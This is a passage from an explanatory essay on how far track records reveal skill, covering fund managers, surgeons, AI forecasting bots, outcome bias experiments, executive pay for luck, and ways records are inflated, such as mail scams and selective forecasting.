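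In a more recent comparison, good records persisted much less among fund managers than among Polymarket traders. Digital Today reports that Gomez-Cram's team applied the same test to actively managed funds, and only about 10% of the managers it classified as skilled kept that label in a second sample, compared with at most about 5% for guessers. Nechepurenko instead attributes the 10% figure to earlier published studies. The 44% figure for Polymarket shows that traders were consistent across events, but because the team divided the events at random, it doesn't show that they stayed good from one year to the next.

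Jonathan Berk and Richard Green explained in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004) how good records could fail to persist even if fund managers differ in skill. They assume that good investment ideas are limited, so a manager's returns fall as the fund grows. Investors move money to managers with good records until those managers can no longer be expected to beat the market after fees.

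Suppose two fund managers, Ana and Ben, each charge 1% a year. With very little money to invest, Ana could beat the market by 5 percentage points before fees and Ben by 3, and each extra $100 million reduces either lead by 1 point. Investors will put money into Ana's fund until it reaches $400 million, when she beats the market by 1 point, which only covers her fee. Ben's fund will reach the same point at $200 million. After that, both funds should match the market after fees, and investors can't tell from their returns who is better. Ana's greater skill shows in the size of her fund and in her fees, which come to $4 million a year against Ben's $2 million.

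The model also explains why investors might sensibly chase good records that do not last. It fits Carhart's worst funds less well, because it predicts that investors will leave a bad fund until it shrinks enough to match the market too. Returns would look equally random if no manager had any skill, so a lack of persistence cannot by itself support the model.

In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015), Berk and Jules van Binsbergen measured skill by multiplying each fund's return above the market, before fees, by the amount of money it managed. By this measure, the average fund beat the market by about $3.2 million a year before fees, and differences between funds lasted for up to ten years. A layperson may therefore be right to conclude from a manager's record that the manager is competent, yet do no better by investing new money with that manager than by buying an index fund.

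Copying successful traders on Polymarket could have the same problem, because a purchase tends to raise the price for the next buyer. Jia and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, built a system that copied selected accounts' trades within five minutes, betting about $1 each time. It paid more than the original trader in 13 of its 20 real purchases and lost about $3 in total. The higher prices cost it only about 20 cents, so most of the loss must have had other causes, including chance. In a simulation with 283 purchases, the system made $44, but one bet on the cryptocurrency Ethereum made $56 and the rest lost money overall.

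The accounts were not very consistent from week to week. Jia and Sun followed 1,101 accounts they had selected as possibly skilled. Those that made a profit in one week had 2.63 times the odds of making one in the next. Knowing the previous week's result improved the Brier score for predicting a profit from 0.249 to 0.231. Much of this improvement came from accounts whose balance had not changed in the previous week. Without them, the score improved only from 0.248 to 0.246. A week is a very short record, so skill could easily go undetected.

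### Surgeons

Unlike a fund's next investment, a surgeon's next operation is not made harder by past success, although that success may attract sicker patients. Surgical records are still hard to judge, because deaths are rare and most surgeons and hospitals perform too few operations of any one kind for their death rates to be a reliable measure of skill.

In *Surgical Mortality as an Indicator of Hospital Quality* (2004), Justin Dimick, Gilbert Welch and John Birkmeyer examined seven operations for which a US government agency had recommended judging hospitals by their death rates. For each operation, they calculated how many cases a hospital would need for an 80% chance of detecting a death rate twice the national average. They then checked how many hospitals performed that many operations in three years.

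| Operation | Cases needed | Hospitals with enough cases |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the skull (craniotomy) | 64 | 33% |
| Removing part of the oesophagus | 77 | 1% |
| Removing part of the pancreas | 86 | 2% |
| Heart surgery on children | 138 | 25% |
| Repairing an aneurysm of the abdominal aorta | 195 | 8% |
| Coronary bypass | 219 | 90% |
| Hip replacement | 2,668 | under 1% |

Hip replacement needs so many cases because only about 0.3% of patients died. The safer an operation is, the less useful its death rate is for judging the people who perform it. Coronary bypass was the only one of the seven operations for which most hospitals had enough cases.

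Individual surgeons have even shorter records. If an operation normally kills 5% of patients, a surgeon who performs it ten times a year would be expected to have 1.5 deaths in three years, or three deaths at twice the normal rate. To keep false alarms below 5%, a regulator would have to wait for five deaths before raising a concern. A surgeon with twice the normal death rate has only about an 18% chance of reaching five, and a 4% chance of having none.

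England's National Health Service began publishing results for individual surgeons in ten specialties in June 2013. That year, *Public reporting of surgeon outcomes*, by Kate Walker and colleagues, warned that surgeons in some specialties did so few operations that one with a raised death rate was unlikely to stand out. Patients might then mistake a lack of evidence against a surgeon for evidence of good work. Walker and colleagues recommended using outcomes that happen more often than death, and reporting results by hospital where individual surgeons have few cases.

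A perfect record can be especially misleading. In *The Zero Mortality Paradox in Surgery* (2008), Dimick and Welch identified US hospitals where no patient had died after a given operation for three years. The following year, these hospitals were generally no safer than others, and patients who had pancreatic cancer surgery there were more likely to die than patients elsewhere. Many of the hospitals had avoided deaths because they operated on very few people. A short run without deaths is therefore a poor way to tell hospitals apart, even though they may differ in quality.

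### AI forecasters

AI systems can answer hundreds of questions in a few months, so they build up records much faster than surgeons do. Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. On yes-or-no questions, its score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero means a tie. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for example 41% where the professionals gave 50%.

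| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Metaculus, and those for summer 2026 come from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The last interval follows from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93.5% of the time. A true lead of several points for either team would also fit the result, so the teams may not be equally accurate.

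The professionals have finished ahead of the bots in all six seasons, but their earlier lead was a poor predictor of the 2026 results. The human team's methods may have changed little, while developers replaced the models behind the bots. The bots also did better in the individual rankings. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. Choosing the best bots still mattered, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08 in summer.

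Some developers have done well repeatedly. Metaculus ranked systems from Preseen, Mantic and Cassi second, fourth and sixth out of 173 in spring 2026. Cassi and Mantic were in fourth and fifth place on 20 August in Metaculus's Summer Cup, which was also open to people (De Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Preseen had come third in the Spring Cup. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the Cup results to exhibition matches. High places in separate competitions are still better evidence than one win, though such cases are easy to find after seeing the results.

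A bot can also lose its rank without getting worse. Metaculus runs its own bots, which give different language models nearly the same instructions. One came first in early 2025 and another came second the next season, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026, when outside developers had better systems.

A bot's rank can also make its record look stronger than it is. *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* reports that one Metaculus bot came 37th of 551 in the Summer 2025 Cup and 23rd of 539 in the next. Most of the people it beat had answered too few questions to compete. Among people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it came 37th of 51 and 23rd of 42.

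ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system led the AI entries, and it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. The institute thinks the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

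Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. They also worked mostly alone, without the teams that had helped them in the Good Judgment Project, and rarely updated their predictions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, but the institute itself acknowledges the problem with the 2024 data and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

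Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, because the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. Copied forecasts could still be accurate, but they would add little to the market. Good Judgment is less convincing when it cites the professionals' large lead in all of Metaculus's contests, because that lead had almost disappeared by spring 2026.

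Some developers point to trading profits instead. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a betting exchange. Another founder said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but notes that the second result could be luck.

The Kalshi profit is more impressive if fewer traders attempted it. A trader who makes only fair bets, which neither gain nor lose money on average, has at most a 35 / 2,000,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, or about 1 in 57,000, whatever the strategy. Jia and Sun counted 1.54 million Polymarket accounts in 2026. If all of them had started with $35 and gambled for $2 million, about 27 could have succeeded by luck. If only 1,000 AI systems had tried, the chance of any succeeding by luck would have been less than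 2%.

Nobody has published the number of AI traders, and founders whose systems lost everything have little reason to discuss it at a conference. Profits on these markets are also very uneven. In Jia and Sun's data, the top 1% of accounts made 89% of the profits, so a few spectacular stories are normal. However, Preseen, which made the claim about Kalshi, has also placed high in forecasting tournaments, which is separate evidence of skill. A full list of its trades would be more informative than the final balance, because it would show whether the money came from thousands of bets or from a few.

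### Why the fields differ

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts who decide well under pressure, such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with good feedback. Experienced firefighters can learn the signs that a building is about to collapse. Kahneman and Klein did not expect people who pick shares or make long-term political forecasts to develop comparable intuition.

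These conditions account for some of the differences between the fields, and competition and the number of cases account for others:

| Field | Evidence of persistence | Number of cases | Feedback | Does success make later success harder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | About 70% stay in the top 2% for another year, with help from teams | About 100 questions a year | Weeks or months | No |
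| Fund managers | Little among good funds, more among bad ones | Many trades, but their results are closely linked | Quick but noisy | Yes, as money flows in |
| Surgeons | Usually too few deaths to tell | Often a few dozen operations | Quick for some complications, slow for others | Hardly |
| AI forecasters | Some developers do well repeatedly | Often 100 to 300 questions a season | Weeks or months | Not in tournaments, but possibly in markets |

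Fund managers get quick feedback, but it teaches them little because share prices are hard to predict, partly due to competition. If a sign reliably showed that a share would rise, traders would buy the share until its price had already risen. Managers can therefore practise for decades without finding signs that keep working.

Human anatomy changes very little, and surgeons can see at once whether a wound is bleeding. They can learn from hundreds of such details, while a patient comparing published death rates sees only a few deaths. A surgeon's skill may therefore last a whole career without showing up in the public record.

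Tournament forecasters are the hardest to fit into this scheme. Their work has several features that, according to Mellers and colleagues, usually go with poor performance, including a changing environment, long waits for feedback and reliance on subjective judgement. Their questions were at least fairly short-term. In the tournament that Himmelstein and colleagues studied, questions stayed open about two to three months on average, whereas Tetlock's earlier study had asked experts to forecast up to five years ahead.

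The best forecasters also had time to look up how often similar events had happened and to change their minds when news arrived, so they did not depend on intuition as a firefighter must. General reasoning ability and a habit of checking the news can last from one year to the next even if nobody has learned to sense what a foreign government will do. Kahneman and Klein's conditions may therefore be necessary for trustworthy intuition but not for a lasting difference in accuracy.

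A tournament also shields good forecasters from the competition that fund managers face, because an accurate forecast does not make the next question harder. Prediction markets offer less protection. If many AI systems trade on the same events, prices will come to reflect most of the information any of them has. Their profits would then shrink even if their forecasts stayed just as accurate, much as a skilled manager's returns do in Berk and Green's model.

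## How do people read outcomes?

People rarely have hundreds of cases to judge someone by. More often they hear how one or two decisions turned out and draw conclusions about the person who made them. Psychologists call it outcome bias when a result affects people's rating of a decision more than it should, given what it reveals about the decision. We can only spot the bias if we know how much the result reveals, which depends on what the person judging already knows.

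### How much should one death count?

Suppose a physician recommended a heart operation and the patient died. A careful physician recommends the operation only when the risk of death is 8%, while a reckless one recommends it when the risk is 24%. A relative of the patient does not know the risk, and initially thought there was a 10% chance that the physician was reckless.

The death is three times as likely if the physician was reckless, so it raises the odds of recklessness from 1:9 to 3:9, or from a probability of 10% to 25%. If the patient had survived, the probability would have fallen slightly, to 8.4%. The relative is right to think less of the physician after the death, but wrong to conclude that the physician is probably reckless. Two deaths in a row would raise the probability only to 50%.

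Now suppose the relative reads the medical notes and learns that the risk was 8%. The physician made the careful choice, so thinking less of the decision because of the death would now be outcome bias.

Baron and Hershey (1988) make the same distinction in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. When we do not know what a decision-maker knew, a bad result is evidence that the risks were high. If we know only that a space shuttle has crashed, it is reasonable to suspect bad decisions. Results are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to lie about what they knew. Results can also teach us the odds for next time, as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck does. *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992) returns to the question of when such judgements are justified.

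### The same decision with different results

To show that people give outcomes too much weight, an experimenter has to tell them everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students 15 medical decisions to rate from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. In some versions his physician decided to operate, and in others the patient made the decision.

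Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online. These are the average ratings in both studies:

| Who decided | Study | Operation succeeded | Patient died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1988 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient | 1988 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician | 2023 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 2023 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

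In the 1988 experiment, students rated pairs of cases that differed only in their result. Across all pairs, they rated the successful version 0.70 points higher on average. They gave both versions the same rating in nearly half of the pairs. Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

Aiyer and colleagues avoided this by showing each person only one version. They found a gap of 1.36 points when the physician decided and 0.86 when the patient did, or 1.10 and 0.77 times the typical spread of the ratings. Psychologists would call gaps of that size large or nearly so. The 1988 figures were 0.53 and 0.21, but the two studies are hard to compare because their designs differ. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the 1988 study.

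The bias did not make most people condemn the decision. Even after a death, the average rating in 2023 stayed above zero, though people disagreed much more than they did after a success. Everyone heard a result before rating the decision, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from credit for success and how much from blame for failure.

Even people who said that results should not count rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether results should count, and seven said no, but those seven still rated successes higher. Four of the eight believed that they had ignored the results, and all four were mistaken. In Aiyer and colleagues' online study, most participants thought that they should take the result into account. Only 44 said that they should not, and they also rated the decision 0.75 points higher when the operation succeeded.

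Some participants may also have suspected that the physician knew more than the description included. Baron and Hershey addressed this by replacing the operation with a gamble on a fair roulette wheel, where the chooser could have no extra information. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing. They also took account of how a rejected gamble would have turned out, rating the choice of the safe $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

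The bias also affected whom people would trust. In another experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown share of red cards. In one version, the classmate tried the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one.

Switching makes sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones. Switching after a win is a mistake, because a red card suggests that the deck has many. The classmate who lost had therefore decided better than the one who won. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. These students could see exactly how the classmate had decided,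 but they gave more weight to the results.

The effect on predictions of competence was smaller. Baron and Hershey told 29 students that a physician had only advised on an operation and had no control over who performed it, then asked them to rate the physician's future competence from 0 to 100. Good results raised the ratings by about 3 points, even after Baron and Hershey removed the answers of students who thought results should count. One participant explained that a good result "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions", as if luck were a lasting trait.

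The evidence that results affect how wise a decision seems is firmer than the evidence that they affect how ethical it seems. Gino, Shu and Bazerman reported in 2010 that chance results affected people's judgements of how ethical a decision was, but the main test in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm this.

### Paying for predictions of coin flips

Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015), in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, studied what people do with their own money by having 378 students in Thailand and Singapore bet on five coin flips. The students supplied the coins, and a different volunteer made each flip. Each student had five sealed envelopes, each containing a prediction for one flip. They could pay 10 tokens to open an envelope before betting, or open it for free after the flip.

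The predictions in the envelopes gave no information about the coin flips. For each flip, about half the envelopes contained a prediction of heads and half a prediction of tails, so about half the students saw a correct prediction whichever way the coin landed. After four flips, 23 students had seen only correct predictions.

Powdthavee and Riyanto set aside the 55 students who bought a prediction before the first flip, since they may have believed in the envelopes from the start. Among the rest, 9% of those who had seen one correct prediction paid for the next. This share rose with each further correct prediction and reached 43% after four. It stayed between about 1% and 4% among students whose predictions had alternated between right and wrong. After four wrong predictions in a row, 17% paid for the next, perhaps because an envelope that is always wrong would be as useful as one that is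 always right.

Most buyers followed the prediction they had bought, and in the last three rounds they bet roughly 30% to 50% more than other students. Students who did well on a probability test were just as susceptible.

Powdthavee and Riyanto consider this irrational, because everybody knew that the coins were fair. But the students did not know where the predictions came from, and a slight suspicion of a trick could have justified buying a prediction. Suppose a student thought there was a 1% chance that the envelopes were always right. Four correct predictions are 16 times as likely under a trick as under guessing, so the probability of a trick would rise to about 14%.

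A student who follows a prediction that is certain to be right wins the amount of the bet, while one who follows a guess gains nothing on average. The fifth prediction would therefore be worth about 14 tokens to someone betting 100, more than its price of 10. After one correct prediction, the same student should put the chance of a trick at 2% and pay no more than 2 tokens. By this calculation, buying early is harder to justify than buying late, and nobody making the minimum bet of 10 tokens could expect to profit.

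Few buyers seem to have reasoned this way. When Powdthavee and Riyanto asked the students in Singapore for their reasons, those who had seen four correct predictions mostly mentioned the past accuracy of the envelopes and did not bring up trickery.

*When Transparency Fails* (Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang, 2024) repeated the experiment with 750 students to test whether it mattered that students didn't know how the predictions were made. Before any betting, some of them saw a diagram of how the predictions had been divided up. Among students who had not seen the diagram, 27% bought a prediction after three correct ones and 36% after four. Among those who had, only 12% and 16% did, and the run of correct predictions no longer had a statistically clear effect. Much of the demand in the original experiment therefore seems to have depended on not knowing where the predictions came from. Those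 students may still have overestimated what a short run could tell them, but they were using it to judge a process they couldn't see.

In two further groups, the 10 tokens went to a charity. After three correct predictions, 68% of the students without the diagram donated to see the next prediction, compared with 32% of those with it. Students with the diagram had nothing left to infer from the run, but it still seemed to encourage them to give. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that these students hoped a good deed would prolong their luck. All these percentages are rough, because only 85 students across the four groups saw three correct predictions and only 44 saw four.

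### Chief executives and the price of oil

Unlike the students with the envelopes, company directors can often see which part of a result was luck. When the price of crude oil rises, an American oil company earns more whatever its chief executive does.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, start from a simple model of what directors should do:

performance = a + b × o + u

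Here a is the chief executive's contribution, o is the oil price, b is the effect of the oil price on the company, and u is luck that nobody can observe. Shareholders cannot see a directly, so they have to base pay partly on performance. They can see o, however, so they should first subtract b × o from performance. If profits rise by $10 million and $8 million of that came from higher oil prices, the chief executive should get credit for the remaining $2 million. Rewarding the other $8 million would make pay riskier without encouraging anyone to work harder. The patient's relative should similarly allow for any visible luck before learning from the result.

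Bertrand and Mullainathan examined the 51 largest American oil companies from 1977 to 1994. Oil prices swung widely in those years for reasons beyond any American executive's control, such as Saudi Arabia's decision to raise production at the end of 1985. The researchers estimated how much of each company's performance the oil price alone would predict, then checked whether executives' pay rose and fell with that part. Pay would not have done so if directors had excluded luck when setting it.

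Pay rose by about 0.38% for each 1% increase in shareholders' wealth in general, and by about 0.35% when the increase came from the oil price, so directors rewarded lucky gains about as much as any others. Bertrand and Mullainathan found the same pattern in 792 large companies in various industries, using exchange rates and the average performance of each industry as measures of luck.

This shows that directors paid for luck, but they may not have mistaken it for skill. An oil executive might be worth more to rival companies when oil prices are high, or directors might want executives to anticipate price changes and respond to them. Bertrand and Mullainathan favour the explanation that many chief executives effectively set their own pay and can take more without attracting attention when profits are high. They found that each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck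 by 23% to 33%. If paying for luck were good policy, companies with stronger oversight would have no reason to do less of it.

On that explanation, the directors were weak or compliant, and their opinion of the chief executive's ability had little effect on the pay. Pay for luck is probably excessive, but it is poor evidence about how people read outcomes. It also became less common in the United States in the decade after 2006, when companies had to disclose more about how they paid executives.

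In the oil data, executives also seemed to gain from good luck without losing from bad luck. Pay rose while the oil price fell in five of the 17 years, but pay never fell in a year when the price rose. Many economists came to accept this asymmetry as fact. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020) tested for it in more than 200 ways in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck* and concluded that it does not exist.

### Surgeons after a death or an unexpected survival

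Physicians who refer patients to a surgeon usually don't see the operation, so they have to judge the surgeon partly by results. Sarsons (2017), in *Interpreting Signals in the Labor Market*, used American Medicare records from 2008 to 2012 to study how physicians changed their referrals after one of their patients died in surgery or survived unexpectedly. She compared male and female surgeons who had performed the same procedure on similar patients.

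| | Female surgeon | Male surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals from that physician after a death | Fell by 34% | Hardly changed |
| Referrals from that physician after an unexpected survival | Rose by 70% | Doubled |
| Medicare income from that physician after a death | Fell by 60% | Fell by 30% |

These are large reactions to a single operation, given how many cases it takes to measure a surgeon's death rate. But a physician can sensibly change referrals a lot after changing their opinion only a little. In the heart operation example, one death should raise the relative's estimate of the risk to the physician's next patient from 9.6% to 12%. That is far from proof of incompetence, but it is a good reason to choose an equally convenient alternative with a risk of 9.6%.

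Sarsons also found that a death or an unexpected survival helped predict another for the same surgeon. Physicians reacted most when they had just begun referring to a surgeon and less as they gained experience of that surgeon's work, which is how a sensible learner would behave.

The difference between men and women is much harder to justify. Sarsons considered whether male surgeons operate on sicker patients, which would make a death weaker evidence of poor skill. This could explain the gap only if the men's patients had a risk 70 percentage points higher for reasons that do not appear in the records. She also checked whether a death predicted worse results for a woman's later patients than for a man's. If anything, women were slightly less likely to have another bad result. The women also did not seem to be turning work away, since referrals from other physicians did not fall.

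Physicians could react differently to the same result because they started with different expectations. Someone who thought women were better surgeons on average would be more surprised by a patient's death under a female surgeon, and less impressed by a success. Sarsons accepts that such beliefs could produce the pattern, but they would not match the abilities of the surgeons in her data. She thinks it more likely that physicians explain surprising results with stereotypes, and so attribute a woman's failure to her ability and her success to chance.

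After a female surgeon's patient died, physicians also became less likely to start referring patients to other women in her specialty, but a death under a male surgeon did not affect referrals to other men. Some of this could be reasonable, because physicians see fewer female surgeons, so each one makes up more of what they know about the group. By that reasoning, a woman's success should also have helped other women, but Sarsons found only weak signs that it did.

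Her comparison cannot show whether physicians gave too much weight to deaths under women or too little to deaths under men. If a death is equally informative about both groups, they must have been wrong about at least one.

Physicians can also learn too little from results because they see so few of them. McCarthy and Richards-Shubik (2026), in *Learning and the Efficiency of Expert Referrals*, studied 4.5 million joint replacements among Medicare patients and found that family doctors adjusted their referrals to their own patients' results. They estimate that if doctors were fully informed about specialists' quality, about a quarter of patients would go to a different specialist, and patients' results would be slightly but meaningfully better.

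## Can a good record be produced without competence?

Someone who knows that people judge by results can control which results they see. A mail scam is the simplest example.

### The mail scam

A swindler writes to 1,024 people about the price of a certain share, telling half that it will rise in the next week and half that it will fall. The price rises, so the swindler drops the 512 people who got the wrong prediction and writes to the other 512, again predicting a rise to half of them and a fall to the rest. If the swindler repeats this each week, after ten weeks one person is left who has received ten correct predictions in a row. The swindler then offers to sell that person an eleventh prediction. The swindler has sent 2,046 letters by then and has not needed to know anything about the stock market.

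Every letter the victim received was right, so they have not overlooked any misses. They can't see the 1,023 people who stopped getting letters. The swindler always produces a record of ten right answers in a row, which an honest guesser rarely achieves.

The victim can still estimate how likely the sender is to be skilled. Any one recipient is as likely to get ten correct letters from the swindler as from a guesser, so the earlier likelihood ratio of about 110 in favour of an adviser who is right 80% of the time still applies. If one in 1,000 people who receive unsolicited predictions gets them from such an adviser, ten correct predictions raise the probability that the sender is skilled to only about 10%. The true proportion may be even lower than one in 1,000, since someone who could predict share prices would gain more by trading than by writing to strangers.

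Fund companies can do something similar legally, by starting several small funds in private and opening only the successful ones to the public. On social media, a person could post opposite predictions from several accounts and delete the ones that failed.

### Forgotten misses

A misleading record can also arise without anyone planning it, because people tend to repeat a striking success and forget the failures. Jiang Xueqin, a lecturer, became famous online for predicting a war between the United States and Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, accepts that he predicted both, but says that most of his hundreds of predictions are unresolved or wrong. She calls the total number of predictions the missing "denominator".

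The website HN Predictions archives predictions from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Its *The Ledger* (2026) matches recent news with earlier comments that predicted it. When Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, the site displayed a comment from a week earlier saying that Huang would "eventually return". The site has also graded 5,807 of the forum's predictions, and only 41% clearly came true. Someone who read only the matches would therefore think the forum's users much better at predicting than they are.

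### Forecasts that can hardly fail

A forecaster can avoid a record of misses by never saying anything definite. In 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan wrote that Soviet power contained the already sprouting seeds of its own decay. The magazine Chief Executive calls this one of the most prescient geopolitical predictions on record, but notes that it took more than 40 years to come true. Kennan gave no date, so nobody could have marked the prediction wrong in 1960 or 1980.

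Vague words have a similar effect. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed in a report that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped write it, later asked his colleagues what odds they'd had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A forecaster who uses such a phrase can claim success if the event happens and, if it doesn't, say it was only a possibility.

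The problem is worse when forecasters grade their own forecasts. Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, publishes ten top risks each January. Its first risk for 2025 was that a lack of international leadership would get a lot worse. At the end of the year, *Top risks of 2025, reviewed*, from the consultancy's subsidiary GZERO Media, called this "an easy call". It may have been, but anyone who disagreed had no figure to check it against.

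Precise forecasts can be easy too. Call the Map's *Prediction game results* (2026) covers a game in which 54 people predicted the winners of American elections in November 2026. The average player got 85.1% of the winners right, which is weak evidence of skill because many American seats are safe for one party. The game therefore also scored players on how well they predicted the margin of victory in close races. The average player missed the margin by 6.9 percentage points, and the game's overall winner missed it by 4.4.

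Another remedy is to score a simple rule on the same questions. MissedTakes' *How Accurate Are NFL Experts' Predictions?* does this for 11,180 predictions about American football, using rules such as "the favourite wins". The pundits averaged 61.9 out of 100, which was 17.6 points better than the rules. Some kinds of question were much easier than others. Predictions about who would make a team averaged 89.6, while those about who would be chosen for the season's honours averaged zero, so a pundit could build a high average by predicting only who would make a team.

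Proper scoring rules do not prevent this, because they do not reward people for choosing useful questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows how much a forecaster can gain by choosing questions selectively. Suppose someone has an average Brier score of 0.16, the expected score for a correct forecast of 20% or 80% (0.2 × 0.8). Lower scores are better. On an event with a true probability of 40%, even a perfect forecast has an expected score of 0.24 (0.4 × 0.6). To protect their average, this person should skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know the probability exactly. People may most need advice on those questions.

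Comparing forecasters only with others who answered the same questions removes most of this advantage but creates others. Someone who knows nothing can copy the crowd's average forecast, which usually beats the average member of the crowd. One of the paper's two writers, who ranked in the top 50 on Metaculus, thought copying could take a newcomer into the top 100 within a few months under the points system used at the time. A dishonest forecaster could also open extra accounts, make terrible forecasts with them, and look better by comparison.

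### Two attempts to keep count

In 2026 two projects tried to supply the missing denominators for public forecasts. The Prediction Archive uses AI to collect tens of thousands of predictions by well-known people and check them against events. It ranks people by the Wilson score, which allows for the number of predictions as well as the share that came true. The usual version takes the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for a person's success rate. If a share p of n predictions came true, this is

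[p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Predictions | Correct | Success rate | Wilson score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 21% |
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 60% |
| 100 | 80 | 80% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 750 | 75% | 72% |

A single lucky prediction therefore earns almost no credit, and a long record can outrank a slightly more accurate short one. The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Prediction Archive*, was surprised to find himself ranked first among individuals. Bryan Caplan had been right a larger share of the time but had made fewer predictions.

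This corrects for short records but not for easy questions. Someone who predicts a thousand near-certainties will rank above an expert who takes on hard questions and gets 70% right. The formula also treats predictions as independent, so ten versions of one correct claim about inflation count as ten successes. Tabarrok warns that some statements the AI counts as predictions seem to be remarks about current events. The archive can show that a pundit is often wrong, but a high rank is much weaker evidence of foresight.

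Mouynes instead graded institutions, using public criteria to score 135 year-ahead outlooks that fifteen banks, consultancies and other bodies had published over ten years. A second researcher scored each one independently. Only 16% of the outlooks named the event that later moved markets, and only three explained how it would affect an investor's portfolio. She complains that these outlooks give no odds or deadlines and leave forecasters no way to be proved wrong.

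Her scoring is good evidence that investors get few usable forecasts from these outlooks. But 16% may not be a bad result, because nobody knows how often an ordinary newspaper reader would have named the same events. Someone also had to decide afterwards which event had moved markets. The scoring might count an outlook as a failure even if it correctly gave an event a 10% chance, and outlooks that listed more risks had more chances to succeed. The scores also couldn't rank the institutions, because each had only about nine outlooks. If every institution had a 16% chance of success each year, about one in five would have no successes in nine years.

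Mouynes runs her own advisory firm, so she has an interest in showing that established outlooks are poor. She also praises a statistical model that named all four semi-finalists of the 2026 football World Cup, but this is another success that can't be judged without knowing the model's other predictions.

Numerical targets are easier to grade. Kunimoto (2026), in *Nobody Knows Anything*, compared Goldman Sachs's original target for the S&P 500 share index with the result in each of the last eleven years. The target was within 3% only once and was too low eight times. If targets were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least eight of eleven would be too low about 11% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of excessive caution. The bank revised its targets during the year, but the revised targets came within 3% in only five of 17 years. A firm that revises its forecasts can quote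 whichever version came closest, so a fair record requires deciding in advance which version counts.

### Safety in agreement

Keeping a complete record changes the incentives of the people it covers. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) how this could be true even if everyone judges reputations rationally.

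Their reasoning works in a simple example. Carla and Dev advise on the same yes-or-no question, and each has a 50% chance of being competent. Competent advisers all see the same evidence, which points to the right answer 80% of the time. Incompetent advisers see only noise, so their answers are separate coin tosses, but they don't know that they are incompetent. If both advisers say what they honestly think, an observer who later learns the answer should estimate the probability that Dev is competent as follows:

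| | Carla was right | Carla was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dev agreed with her | 65% | 46% |
| Dev disagreed with her | 13% | 53% |

Being wrong alone badly damages an adviser's reputation, because two competent advisers would have said the same thing, but a shared mistake does little harm, since the evidence may have misled them both.

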